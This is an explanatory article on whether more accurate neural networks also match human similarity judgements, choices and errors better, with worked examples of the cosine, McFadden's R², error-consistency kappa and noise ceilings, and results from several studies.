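# Do neural networks that perform better also predict human behaviour better?

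## What does it mean for a neural network to match human behaviour?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many stages of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the network's rules by adjusting millions or billions of internal weights until the outputs suit some goal, such as naming the object in a photograph. Psychologists and neuroscientists also use these networks as models of people. They give a network and a group of volunteers the same material and check how well the network predicts what the volunteers do, such as which pictures they call similar, which objects they misname, how long they spend reading a word, or which gamble they take.

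Many of these researchers expected networks that were better at their tasks to also be better models of people. Testing that expectation requires defining some terms.

### From photograph to prediction

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 used in much of the early work, receives a photograph of a zebra as a grid of numbers giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. It has eight layers, or successive stages of calculation, each working on the numbers produced by the one before. Units in the first layer respond to edges at particular angles, and later layers combine these responses into more complex patterns. The seventh layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, which the eighth turns into 1,000 scores, one for each possible category. A final step converts the scores into probabilities, and if training has gone well, "zebra" gets the highest.

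The list of numbers at a given layer is the network's representation of the photograph, also called an embedding. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) define a representation as a function f: X → ℝⁿ, which assigns a list of n numbers to every input. Researchers can learn little from one list alone, but they can compare two. For example, they can multiply each of the zebra's numbers by the matching number for a horse and add up the products. The total, called the inner product, measures how similarly the network represents the two animals. It should be lower for a zebra and a lorry.

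People in experiments press keys and give ratings, so a researcher needs a readout to compare their behaviour with a network's representation. A readout is a rule or small fitted model that turns the representation, which might be a list of 4,096 numbers, into a predicted response. The inner product is a readout for similarity ratings that needs no fitting, but other readouts do. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear model to the layer just before a classifier's output and used its estimates to predict which option a person would choose. When such a prediction fails, either the representation or the readout may be the cause.

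The content of a representation depends on how engineers trained the network. In supervised training, they show it labelled images and adjust the weits until its outputs match the labels. Self-supervised training uses no labels. One common method, SimCLR, makes the representations of an image and an altered copy of it more similar, and those of different images less similar. Image-text training, best known from the model CLIP, makes the representation of each image more similar to that of its caption. Among language models, a base model has learned only to predict text. Developers make a post-trained model by training a base model further to follow instructions, reason or please users.

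### Three senses of "alignment"

Behavioural alignment is how closely a model's outputs, or predictions made from its representations, match what people do. It differs from accuracy because it includes matching people's mistakes. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, had 45 vision models name a set of filled silhouettes and compared their answers with those of ten human observers. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the observers, but only four of those matched the observers' errors as closely as the observers matched one another's. SigLIP, an image-text model, was more accurate than the observers but shared little of their error pattern, while CLIP was about as accurate as they were and shared nearly all of it.

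Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Systems can behave alike without it. For example, a table that stored every answer people gave in an experiment with pictures would reproduce their behaviour perfectly without representing the pictures at all. In practice, it is more common for representations to align when behaviour does not. Athreya and Malladi found that small open models that answer questions about images did poorly at picking the odd object out of three. Image encoders of the kind built into these models carry much of the organisation the task requires, but little of it reached the written answers.

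Matching human behaviour is also different from value alignment, which is whether a system acts as people want it to. A pocket calculator does what its owner wants, but it does not make the mistakes its owner would make in long multiplication. If it did, it would model the owner better but be useless as a calculator. Conversely, a sales program could predict a customer's impulse purchases very accurately and use those predictions against the customer.

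Some researchers see a connection between human-like representations and value alignment. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, argue that a machine has to share people's concepts before it can work out their values, because what people want depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation. In experiments in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), agents with more human-like representations learned human values faster and made fewer unsafe choices while learning. Both papers suggest that resembling humans helps with value alignment, but that doesn't make the two the same.

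In other fields, these terms can refer to something other than resemblance to people. Papers on language models often call a post-trained model "aligned", meaning value alignment. In AI safety, as *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) explains, "behavioural" alignment refers to methods that work on a model's inputs and outputs, and "representational" alignment refers to methods that work on its internal activations.

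### Why researchers expected performance and human fit to rise together

One reason to expect better networks to behave more like people is that people are already good at tasks such as recognising objects and understanding sentences. If a hard task has few good solutions, and people have already acquired one through evolution and learning, then a network that gets better at the task should move towards the same solution, even without training on human data.

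The first strong evidence came from monkeys. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques while the animals viewed 5,760 images of objects on cluttered backgrounds. This area is the highest stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. They then ran thousands of candidate networks on the same images. For each network, they measured how well a simple classifier could read the object's category from the network's output, and how well a weighted sum of its outputs predicted the responses at each neural site. The two scores had a correlation of 0.55 among networks drawn at random and 0.78 among networks optimised for categorisation. The networks that categorised best predicted the neural responses as well as networks selected for predicting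 them.

In the same study, an imaginary "ideal observer" with perfect knowledge of every category label predicted the neurons significantly less well than the best network did. Perfect performance is therefore not enough to predict the neurons best, and the kind of network matters too. The best network also only matched human accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether the trend continues above that level.

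Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, found a similar result with a different method. Using brain scans of people and cell recordings from monkeys, they tabulated how differently the inferior temporal (IT) cortex responded to each pair of 96 images, and made the same table for each of 37 model representations. Representations that better separated living from non-living things tended to have tables closer to the brain's, with correlations of 0.75 for people and 0.68 for monkeys. The correlations were still 0.45 and 0.67 when the comparison used only pairs from within a category, which suggests that the relation doesn't arise only because IT also groups things by category.

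Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another, while weak models' representations varied. They argue that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) formalise this idea in *Contravariance Theory*, with theorems about pairs of networks that solve the same task. Suppose a linear map carries one network's activations onto the other's at two adjacent layers. Then the share of units in the earlier layer that match one to one is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in that layer and m is the minimum number that any solution to the task must use. If the task needs every unit, they all match. For such networks, agreement at the last layer also implies agreement at all earlier layers. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and machines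 is "probably inevitable".

The guarantee depends heavily on its conditions. If a layer has 4,096 units and the task needs 400, the bound guarantees a match for only about a tenth of the units, and large networks may well have more units than they need. The evidence for convergence among models has also weakened somewhat. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with a network's width and depth even when two representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, using scores from shuffled data as the zero point, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure between vision and language models disappeared, but agreement about which items are nearest neighbours remained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes such conflicting findings to the different criteria researchers chose.

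A larger gap in the argument is that models could converge on one another without converging on people. The argument assumes that people and networks face the same task, but people look at pictures for purposes that a labelling contest leaves out. People also make mistakes because they tire, hurry or forget. A model with perfect accuracy makes no mistakes, so it cannot match people's errors, whatever its representations are like.

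### Six sets of photographs

The best-known early test of neural networks against human judgements, rather than neurons, came from psychology. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths began with photographs of animals in *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (2016). Their full study, *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017), used six sets of 120 photographs each: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people recruited online rated the similarity of pairs of images from the same set on a scale from 0 to 10. Every possible pair received ten ratings, for a total of 428,400.

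Peterson and his co-authors took four classifiers (AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet) trained on 1.2 million labelled images, and used the last layer before the category scores as each network's representation of an image. They took the inner product of two images' representations as the predicted similarity. They also tried a second readout that gives each number in the representation its own weight, fitting the weights to part of the human ratings and testing them on the rest. The table gives the share of the variation in human ratings that the predictions account for, using VGG, the best network on every set.

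| Image set | Agreement among raters | Unweighted | Reweighted, tested on new images | Reweighted, tested on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

A network that had learned only labels thus accounted for over half of the variation for animals and under a fifth for furniture. People's ratings of the animals formed tight clusters and a sensible family tree, but the unweighted representation showed neither. Reweighting restored most of this structure, which suggests that the network already contained much of the relevant information but in the wrong proportions. The fourth column calls for some caution, though, because the average across the six sets was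 0.49 when the test images were wholly new, against 0.68 when only the pairings were new. The weights also transferred poorly between sets. Those fitted to fruits accounted for only 0.14 of the variation for animals, far less than the unweighted representation did. In a separate test, however, Peterson and colleagues used the reweighted similarities to sort new photographs into categories, and volunteers learned these categories more easily than ones built from the unweighted similarities.

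Two of the study's results bear more directly on whether better models fit people better than the high scores that later writers often cite. First, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet each made at most half as many labelling errors as AlexNet, yet all four networks predicted the human ratings about equally well. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but this is not what one would expect from the monkey data. Second, the fit to human ratings rose from layer to layer in AlexNet, peaked at the last layer before the category scores, and fell at the scores themselves. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte had seen the same drop in the fit to the human brain data, from 0.24 at the seventh layer to 0.13 at the eighth.

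Agreement with people peaked at a different stage when the task changed. In *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (2016), volunteers had to decide quickly whether a briefly shown picture contained an animal. The networks' accuracy rose through their later stages until it passed the volunteers' accuracy, but the volunteers' decisions agreed best with the intermediate stages. People in a hurry may use less elaborate features than people who can take their time over a rating.

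Comparing stages within one network is only a stand-in for comparing better and worse networks. The question is about a whole set of models, each scored on its task performance, by the task's own standard, and on its fit to human responses. Plotting human fit against task performance shows whether fit keeps rising, levels off or falls as performance improves, and whether the pattern depends on the task.

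## How is the fit between a model and human behaviour measured?

To plot human fit against task performance, a researcher has to turn people's responses and a model's outputs into a single number that measures how closely they match. The formula depends on what people did in the experiment, such as judging which things are alike, choosing between options, or giving answers that were right or wrong. Different formulas give scores on different scales, and the same model can do well on one and badly on another.

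### Similarity: the odd one out

Much of the recent work on similarity draws on THINGS, a database of 26,107 photographs covering 1,854 kinds of object. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) published 4.70 million judgements that 12,340 people made online, using one photograph of each kind of object. In this odd-one-out task, a person sees three photographs and clicks on the one least like the other two, deciding for themselves what makes an object odd. People earned ten cents for every twenty judgements and typically took just under three seconds over each. The researchers threw out about 15% of the responses because they came from workers who answered too fast, repeated themselves too much or kept changing their stated age.

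Most of the 1.06 billion possible triplets never came up, but each pair of objects appeared together about eight times on average, with a different third object each time. The third object matters because it sets the context. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which described an early part of the data, gives the example of tomato and milk, which people might put together if the third object is a table, since both are food. If the third object is wine, they might put milk and wine together instead, since both are drinks.

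The odd-one-out task has an advantage over the 0-to-10 ratings that Peterson and his co-authors collected, where one person's 7 may be another's 5. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) points out that odd-one-out choices do not depend on how people use a rating scale.

A network cannot click on a photograph, so researchers need a rule that turns its representations into a choice. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, find the most similar pair of the three and call the remaining image the odd one out. They measure similarity with the cosine, which is the inner product of two representations divided by their lengths:

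cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Dividing by the lengths prevents an image from counting as similar to everything just because its numbers are large.

Suppose a network represented each object by only two numbers: tomato (4, 1), milk (3, 2), wine (4, 3) and table (1, 4). The inner product of tomato and milk is 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14, their lengths are √17 and √13, and their cosine is 14/√221, or about 0.942. The table below lists all six pairs, with an invented human ranking.

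| Pair | Network's similarity | Network's rank | People's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk and wine | 0.998 | 1 | 1 |
| Tomato and milk | 0.942 | 2 | 3 |
| Tomato and wine | 0.922 | 3 | 2 |
| Wine and table | 0.776 | 4 | 4 |
| Milk and table | 0.740 | 5 | 6 |
| Tomato and table | 0.471 | 6 | 5 |

For tomato, milk and table, the closest pair is tomato and milk, so the table is the odd one out. If wine replaces the table, the closest pair is milk and wine, so the tomato is the odd one out. The network's representations are the same in both cases, but changing the third object changes the odd one out, as it does for people.

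A network's zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the person's. "Zero-shot" means that nothing was fitted to human judgements first. Random guessing gets a third of triplets right, but a model can beat that without using the pictures. Athreya and Malladi found that always answering "1" would score 39% on their sample of 500 THINGS triplets, because the human choice was in that position more often. Some small models gave that answer almost every time.

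Even a zero-shot score depends partly on the researcher's choices. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, Muttenthaler and colleagues tried both the category scores and the layer before them, and reported whichever matched people better. Researchers can also score only part of a representation. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes a test that reduces each model's representation to 50 dimensions, sets half of them to zero and computes the accuracy from the rest. This lets researchers compare the dimensions that many models share with those peculiar to one model.

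The alternative is to fit the readout to human judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues multiplied each representation by a square table of weights, W, and used the inner product of the results as the similarity, S. They then converted the three similarities in a triplet into probabilities. For images i, j and k, the probability that i and j are the closest pair is

p(i, j) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

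The fitting procedure adjusts W to give high probabilities to the pairs that people left together, with a penalty that keeps the weights small. The penalty is needed because a representation of 4,096 numbers requires nearly 17 million weights, and the study had only 1.46 million judgements to fit them. For the same reason, the researchers tested the fitted readout on images left out of the fitting.

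Peterson and his co-authors' reweighting was a simpler version of this, with one weight for each number in the representation, whereas the full table can also combine different numbers. As with the reweighting, a fitted accuracy far above the zero-shot one suggests that the network had the information but in the wrong proportions. The fitted score is a more lenient test, and it partly reflects the human data used to fit W. The model with the best fitted score may not be the right model of people.

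Other experiments yield a similarity for every pair of images in a set. In one method, people drag pictures around a screen until the distances between them reflect how alike they are. A researcher can then list the similarities of all pairs for people, do the same for the network, and compare the order of the two lists. This is a form of representational similarity analysis, and the usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation:

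ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. In the table above, four of the six pairs differ by one rank, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. A real comparison is much larger. One of the sets that Muttenthaler and colleagues used has 118 images, which makes 6,903 pairs.

Using ranks avoids the assumption that a network's cosines and people's distances have the same scale, but it counts every pair equally. In a varied set, most pairs are of unrelated things, such as a tomato and a bus, so a network can score well by separating broad categories even if it gets the differences between breeds of dog wrong.

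### Choices: the probability of each response

Odd-one-out accuracy measures only whether a prediction matches the human choice, not how confident the prediction was. If the cosines for tomato, milk and table go straight into the probability formula above, tomato and milk are the closest pair with a probability of 41%. If a researcher multiplies the cosines by ten first, the probability rises to 88%. The network picks table as the odd one out in both cases, but the second prediction is much more confident and should be penalised more if people disagree.

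Negative log-likelihood adds this cost. For each trial, a researcher takes the probability, p, that the model gave to the response the person actually made, and adds up the negative logarithms:

L = −Σ ln p

A lower total means a better fit. A response that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the total, one at 0.5 adds 0.69, and one at 0.1 adds 2.30. These values are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

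The total grows with the number of trials, so it is hard to interpret alone. Demircan and colleagues used McFadden's R², which compares the model's total with that of a model that guesses at random:

R² = 1 − L_model / L_random

In one experiment, each person saw 120 photographs and decided which of two dinosaurs would want each one as a gift. A random guesser gives every response a probability of 0.5, so its negative log-likelihood is 0.693 nats per response, or 83.2 nats in total. A model with a total of 58.2 nats would have an R² of 1 − 58.2/83.2, or 0.30. R² is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

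In this example, an R² of 0.30 means that the model assigned people's responses a typical probability (the geometric mean) of 0.62, compared with the guesser's 0.5. It does not mean that the model predicted 30% of the choices or explained 30% of the variation. A score of 0.30 could also be very good. If a person favoured one dinosaur on each trial but unpredictably picked the other a fifth of the time, a model that assigned exactly these probabilities would have an expected R² of only 0.28.

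Overconfidence can lower R² sharply. For the same person, a model that always gave the favoured option a probability of 0.99 would predict their choice correctly 80% of the time, but its R² would be about −0.34, worse than guessing. The choice of baseline also matters. If people press the left key on 70% of trials, a model that always gives that key a probability of 0.7, regardless of the pictures, scores 0.12 relative to guessing.

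Demircan and colleagues reduced the problem of overconfidence with a two-stage readout. First, a linear model learned only from the images and correct answers that the person had already seen. Then a regression estimated how strongly people's choices followed the linear model's predictions, and the researchers scored it on trials left out of the fitting. The R² is therefore a score for the whole procedure, including the assumption that people learn from feedback the way a linear model does.

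### Errors: do they fall on the same images?

Two observers could each misname 30 pictures out of 100 without sharing a single mistake. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed error consistency to measure how much observers' mistakes overlap. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters.

The calculation begins with the observed agreement, c_obs, which is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Some of this would happen by chance. If the observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

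c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

If people are right on 70 of 100 images and a model is right on 90, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66. If people are also wrong on six of the ten images the model gets wrong, both are right on 66 images. Observed agreement is then (66 + 6)/100, or 0.72, and kappa is (0.72 − 0.66)/(1 − 0.66), or about 0.18. If the errors were unrelated, the expected overlap would be three images and kappa would be 0.

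This calculation uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so if a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it an oven, the two count as agreeing. Athreya and Malladi also report the share of images on which a model gives the most common human answer. When that answer is wrong, a model scores higher by giving it than by giving the correct one.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that consistent errors are necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, so a high kappa doesn't prove that a network works as people do. Kappa is better for ruling out a shared strategy, since two observers whose errors are unrelated are probably using different ones.

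A difference in accuracy also limits kappa, whatever strategies the model and people use. In the example, the model makes ten errors and people make thirty. Even if people get all ten of the model's errors wrong too, they miss twenty more images that the model gets right, so agreement can't exceed 0.80 and kappa can't exceed 0.14/0.34, or 0.41. The next table repeats this calculation for models of different accuracy, with people at 70% throughout.

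| Model's accuracy | Chance agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 98% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Once models pass human accuracy, the highest possible kappa falls with every further gain in accuracy, so a plot of kappa against accuracy must eventually turn down. A fall in kappa beyond human accuracy could come from a change in how the network processes images, or only from this falling maximum.

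Geirhos and colleagues published limits on kappa for each level of chance agreement, rather than for each pair of accuracies. Accuracies of 70% and 90% give a chance agreement of 0.66 and limit kappa to 0.41. The published limit for 0.66 is 1, because two observers who are both right 78% of the time have the same chance agreement and can reach a kappa of 1. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low consistency between people and networks in the 2020 study to large differences in accuracy.

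Athreya and Malladi argue that a model's accuracy does not determine its kappa. They show that kappa is a rescaled covariance between the model's successes and the share of people who get each image right, so it measures whether the model tends to get the same images wrong as people do. However, the range of possible kappas narrows as accuracy nears 100%, because the successes of a model that is nearly always right hardly vary from image to image. In their data, the observers averaged 72% and the most accurate model reached 85%, so that model could have reached a kappa of about 0.62 against an observer of average accuracy. The highest kappa for any model was 0.59, and most were far lower, so this limit doesn't explain why most of the accurate models failed to match people's errors.

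### How far to trust a kappa

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more concrete meaning. Imagine a model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the images. On the rest, it is right or wrong at random, with the same accuracy as the person. The two agree on every copied image and at the chance rate on the others, so

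c_obs = c + (1 − c) × c_exp

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives κ = c. So if a model and a person were equally accurate and the model copied 40% of the person's results, kappa would be 0.4.

When the person and the model have unequal accuracies, kappa is c, the share of results the model copies from the person, multiplied by a correction factor. For right and wrong answers, the factor is 2p(1 − p)/(1 − c_exp), where p is the person's accuracy. With people at 70% and the model at 90%, it is 0.42/0.34, or 1.24. Copied results are right only 70% of the time, so to reach 90% overall the model can copy at most a third of its results, even if it gets everything else right. Kappa can therefore be at most a third of 1.24, which gives the ceiling of 0.41.

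When people get half the images right, the factor is exactly 1 and kappa equals the copied share, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend using images on which people are right half the time to compare models of different accuracies. This makes kappa easier to interpret but does not remove the ceiling. On such images, a model with 90% accuracy could copy at most 20% of people's results, and one with 98% accuracy at most 4%.

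Kappa also varies by chance, since a handful of images can change the score. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means recalculating kappa many times on images drawn at random from the experiment, with repeats allowed. With 400 trials, the range that contains 95% of the results is about 0.2 wide, so a measured kappa of 0.5 is compatible with values from about 0.4 to 0.6. When observers are nearly always right, the range is even wider and the estimates also tend to be too low. On *LAION-C* (2025), a test with heavily distorted pictures, kappas between people and models ran from 0.15 to 0.45, a spread only about one and a half times as wide as the 95% range at 400 trials.

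Klein and colleagues then reanalysed two well-known comparisons. In the benchmark model-vs-human, 52 networks and small groups of people, usually four to six, name objects in pictures altered in 17 ways, for example with inverted colours or added noise. The main result, that people were more consistent with one another than any network was with them, still held. The order of the networks was less certain, because each network's range overlapped with its neighbours' ranges. When the researchers recalculated the ranking from resampled data, its average correlation with the original was 0.88 on Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. This means about 94% of pairs kept their order. Large differences in rank are therefore probably real, but small ones may not be.

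The second reanalysis covered Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by their resemblance to brains and behaviour. An image-text model trained with the CLIP method ranked first for error consistency, but the confidence intervals showed that any of the other networks in the top ten could have ranked second. These intervals are rougher because Brain-Score does not store responses to individual images, so the researchers had to simulate them. Many published kappas have no confidence interval, but a claim that one network's errors are slightly more human-like than another's needs one before it can count as evidence about whether better-performing networks fit human behaviour better.

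Their advice is to collect at least 1,000 trials from each observer and to choose images that give an accuracy of around 75%, and never above 90%. This conflicts slightly with the recommendation that people should be right half the time, so an experimenter may have to choose between narrower ranges and an easier interpretation. Ordinary photographs are too easy for either target. Geirhos and colleagues note that people and networks are right on about 96% of them, which would leave around six errors in 160 pictures. Experiments on error consistency therefore use silhouettes, line drawings and distorted images, often shown for a fifth of a second. Their results describe vision under difficult conditions and may not carry over to everyday vision.

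### Noise ceilings

People disagree, so no model can match all of them. If 25 people judge the same triplet and 17 pick the lamp, a model that gives one answer per triplet can agree with at most 68% of them. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could get, given this disagreement. A score of 60% is poor if the ceiling is 95%, but very good if the ceiling is 62%.

THINGS has several published ceilings. To measure disagreement, the researchers showed sets of 1,000 triplets to many people. Hebart and colleagues report ceilings of 68.9%, 68.7% and 67.7% from three such sets, each plus or minus about one percentage point. Muttenthaler and colleagues report 67.2%, based on 25 responses to each triplet. Differences this small could easily come from which people and triplets were sampled.

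Hebart and colleagues also report a ceiling of 86.3%, which is how often a person made the same choice when shown the same triplet twice. Only 16 to 20 other triplets came in between, so people may have remembered their first answer, and the researchers treat the figure as an upper limit. The gap between 68% and 86% suggests that much of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. A model fitted to one person might get past 68%, but a model that gives everyone the same answer cannot.

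Athreya and Malladi used 86.3% as the ceiling for models that give everyone the same answer, although they scored those models against the most common human choice, which is more predictable than a single person's. The best model in their odd-one-out test, GPT-5.5, matched the human choice on 56.2% of triplets. That is 65% of a ceiling of 86.3%, or 84% of a ceiling of 67.2%. If the scale starts at one-third, the score expected from guessing, rather than at zero, the figures become 43% and 67%. A reader who sees only "percentage of the noise ceiling" cannot tell which ceiling or starting point was used.

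For correlations, researchers often give the ceiling as a range. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026), people judged the similarity of faces, and the ideal prediction was the average of their rankings. The upper bound is how well that average predicts each participant's rankings when their own are included in it, and the lower bound is how well it predicts them when their own are left out.

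The upper bound is too generous, because each person's answers are included in the average used to predict them. According to *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), even if the data were pure noise, the upper bound would be about 1/√n for n participants, which is 0.13 for the 61 in that study. The study compared models with brain responses to street scenes, but the arithmetic is the same for behaviour. Its best model reached 51% of the lower bound. After a standard correction for noise in the brain data, the same model accounted for 21% of the reliable variance. The two figures differ mostly because only the second is a squared correlation.

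With error consistency, the usual ceiling is the average kappa between pairs of people, and a model can exceed it. Suppose two people each misname the same 20 hard pictures out of 100, and each also slips up on 10 easy ones, a different 10 for each person. Their kappa with each other is 0.52. A model that misnames only the 20 hard pictures reproduces the errors they share and none of their random slips, so its kappa with each person is higher, at 0.74.

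Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, calculated how large this gap can be. On the model-vs-human benchmark, people have an average kappa of 0.43 with one another, but the best possible set of responses would have a kappa of 0.674 with them, at an accuracy close to their own. A model that scores above 0.43 may therefore still fall short of the maximum, and is not "more human than humans". Athreya and Malladi checked their own ceiling by comparing each observer with the average of the other nine, and got 0.487 instead of 0.489. This rules out the worry that an average is easier to match than an individual, but each observer in that check still made random errors, which a model need not make.

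Ceilings also depend on how people saw the material. In *HumanVQA* (2026), participants answered questions about images under several viewing conditions. A participant's kappa with the other participants was 0.63 in one condition and 0.37 in another, where the image appeared only briefly. The best kappa between a model and the human consensus was about 0.4, which would be well below 0.63 but slightly above 0.37.

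The table below sets out what a researcher can and cannot conclude from each score.

| Measure | What a high score shows | What the score cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy | The representation already groups images as people do | Whether a network with a low score lacks the information or has it in the wrong proportions |
| Fitted odd-one-out accuracy | A linear readout can recover people's judgements from the representation, even for new images | How human-like the representation was before the fitting |
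| Rank correlation of similarities | People and the network put pairs in a similar order across the whole set | Whether they agree on fine distinctions, if broad categories dominate the set |
| McFadden's R² | The model gives high probabilities to the responses people make | Whether a low score comes from a poor model or from unpredictable people, unless there is a noise ceiling |
| Error consistency (kappa) | People and the model find the same items hard | Whether they give the same wrong answers, or whether a low score comes from unequal accuracies, unless the accuracies are also given |

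## Do better vision models judge similarity more as people do?

AlexNet names about 57% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, and some networks built about a decade later name 89%. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared nearly 80 networks and found that, despite this progress in classification, networks' similarity judgements had become almost no more like people's.

Most of the networks were ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to designs ten years newer. The study also tested seven self-supervised networks, ten image-text models, and ViT-G/14, a very large classifier that Google had trained on about three billion labelled images. The human data were 1.46 million odd-one-out judgements from THINGS and two smaller sets in which 20 people arranged photographs on a screen by similarity. One set had 118 photographs, and the other had 144, with three photographs for each of 48 kinds of object.

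### Accuracy and the odd one out

Across all the networks, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.10 with zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy. To check whether the triplet format explained the low correlation, the researchers made 50,000 triplets from another labelled collection, each with two pictures from the same broad category, such as vehicles, and one from a different category. On these triplets, where the labels determine the correct answer, the correlation was 0.70. So more accurate networks were better at finding the odd one out by category, but not at finding the one people would choose.

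The table shows some of the networks. Guessing would score 33.3%, and the noise ceiling is 67.2%. The last column gives the score after fitting a linear transformation to human judgements of other objects.

| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Zero-shot odd-one-out | Fitted odd-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet labels | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| VGG-13 | ImageNet labels | 69.9% | 52.2% | 55.8% |
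| NASNet-L | ImageNet labels | 80.8% | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| SimCLR | Self-supervised, contrasting different images | 69.7% | 47.3% | 56.4% |
| SwAV | Self-supervised, no such contrast | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| ViT-S/32 | ImageNet labels | 72.2% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| ViT-S/32 | Larger ImageNet, about 21,000 categories | 72.9% | 46.2% | 56.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Image-text | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | Three billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

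NASNet-L is 24 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet, but only about one point better at matching people's similarity judgements. Architecture, the way a network's layers are arranged and connected, made little difference when the training objective stayed the same. Size also made little difference, as a 50-layer ResNet scored 51.0% and a 101-layer one scored 50.9%. Higher ImageNet accuracy did not predict a better fit on the two sets of arranged photographs either.

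The training objective mattered much more. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared versions of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives. One used label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label. Another scored each category only by the angle between the list of numbers representing the image and the list representing the category. The two versions had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 77.6% and 77.9%, but their odd-one-out scores were 45.8% and 52.8%. Among the self-supervised networks, SimCLR and others that contrast different images matched people better than SwAV and similar networks, even though SwAV was more accurate on ImageNet.

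Training data also affected how well networks matched people. The two rows for ViT-S/32 show the same design trained on different collections. Training on the larger collection barely changed its ImageNet accuracy but raised its zero-shot score by six points and its fitted score by eight. However, networks trained on EcoSet, which was designed partly to make networks more like people, matched people less well than networks trained on ImageNet.

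### What the linear transformation recovered

CLIP shows how much the readout can change the result. Its zero-shot score was below AlexNet's, but after the transformation it was almost seven points above. The transformation also improved the fit to both sets of arranged photographs, although the researchers had fitted it only to THINGS, so it had captured something more general than the particulars of one experiment.

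Accuracy was still not a good predictor after fitting, since its correlation with odd-one-out accuracy rose only to about 0.22. Among the image-text models, the more accurate ones matched people less well before fitting but slightly better afterwards. Their extra accuracy had therefore not removed the information people use, or at least not beyond what a linear readout could recover.

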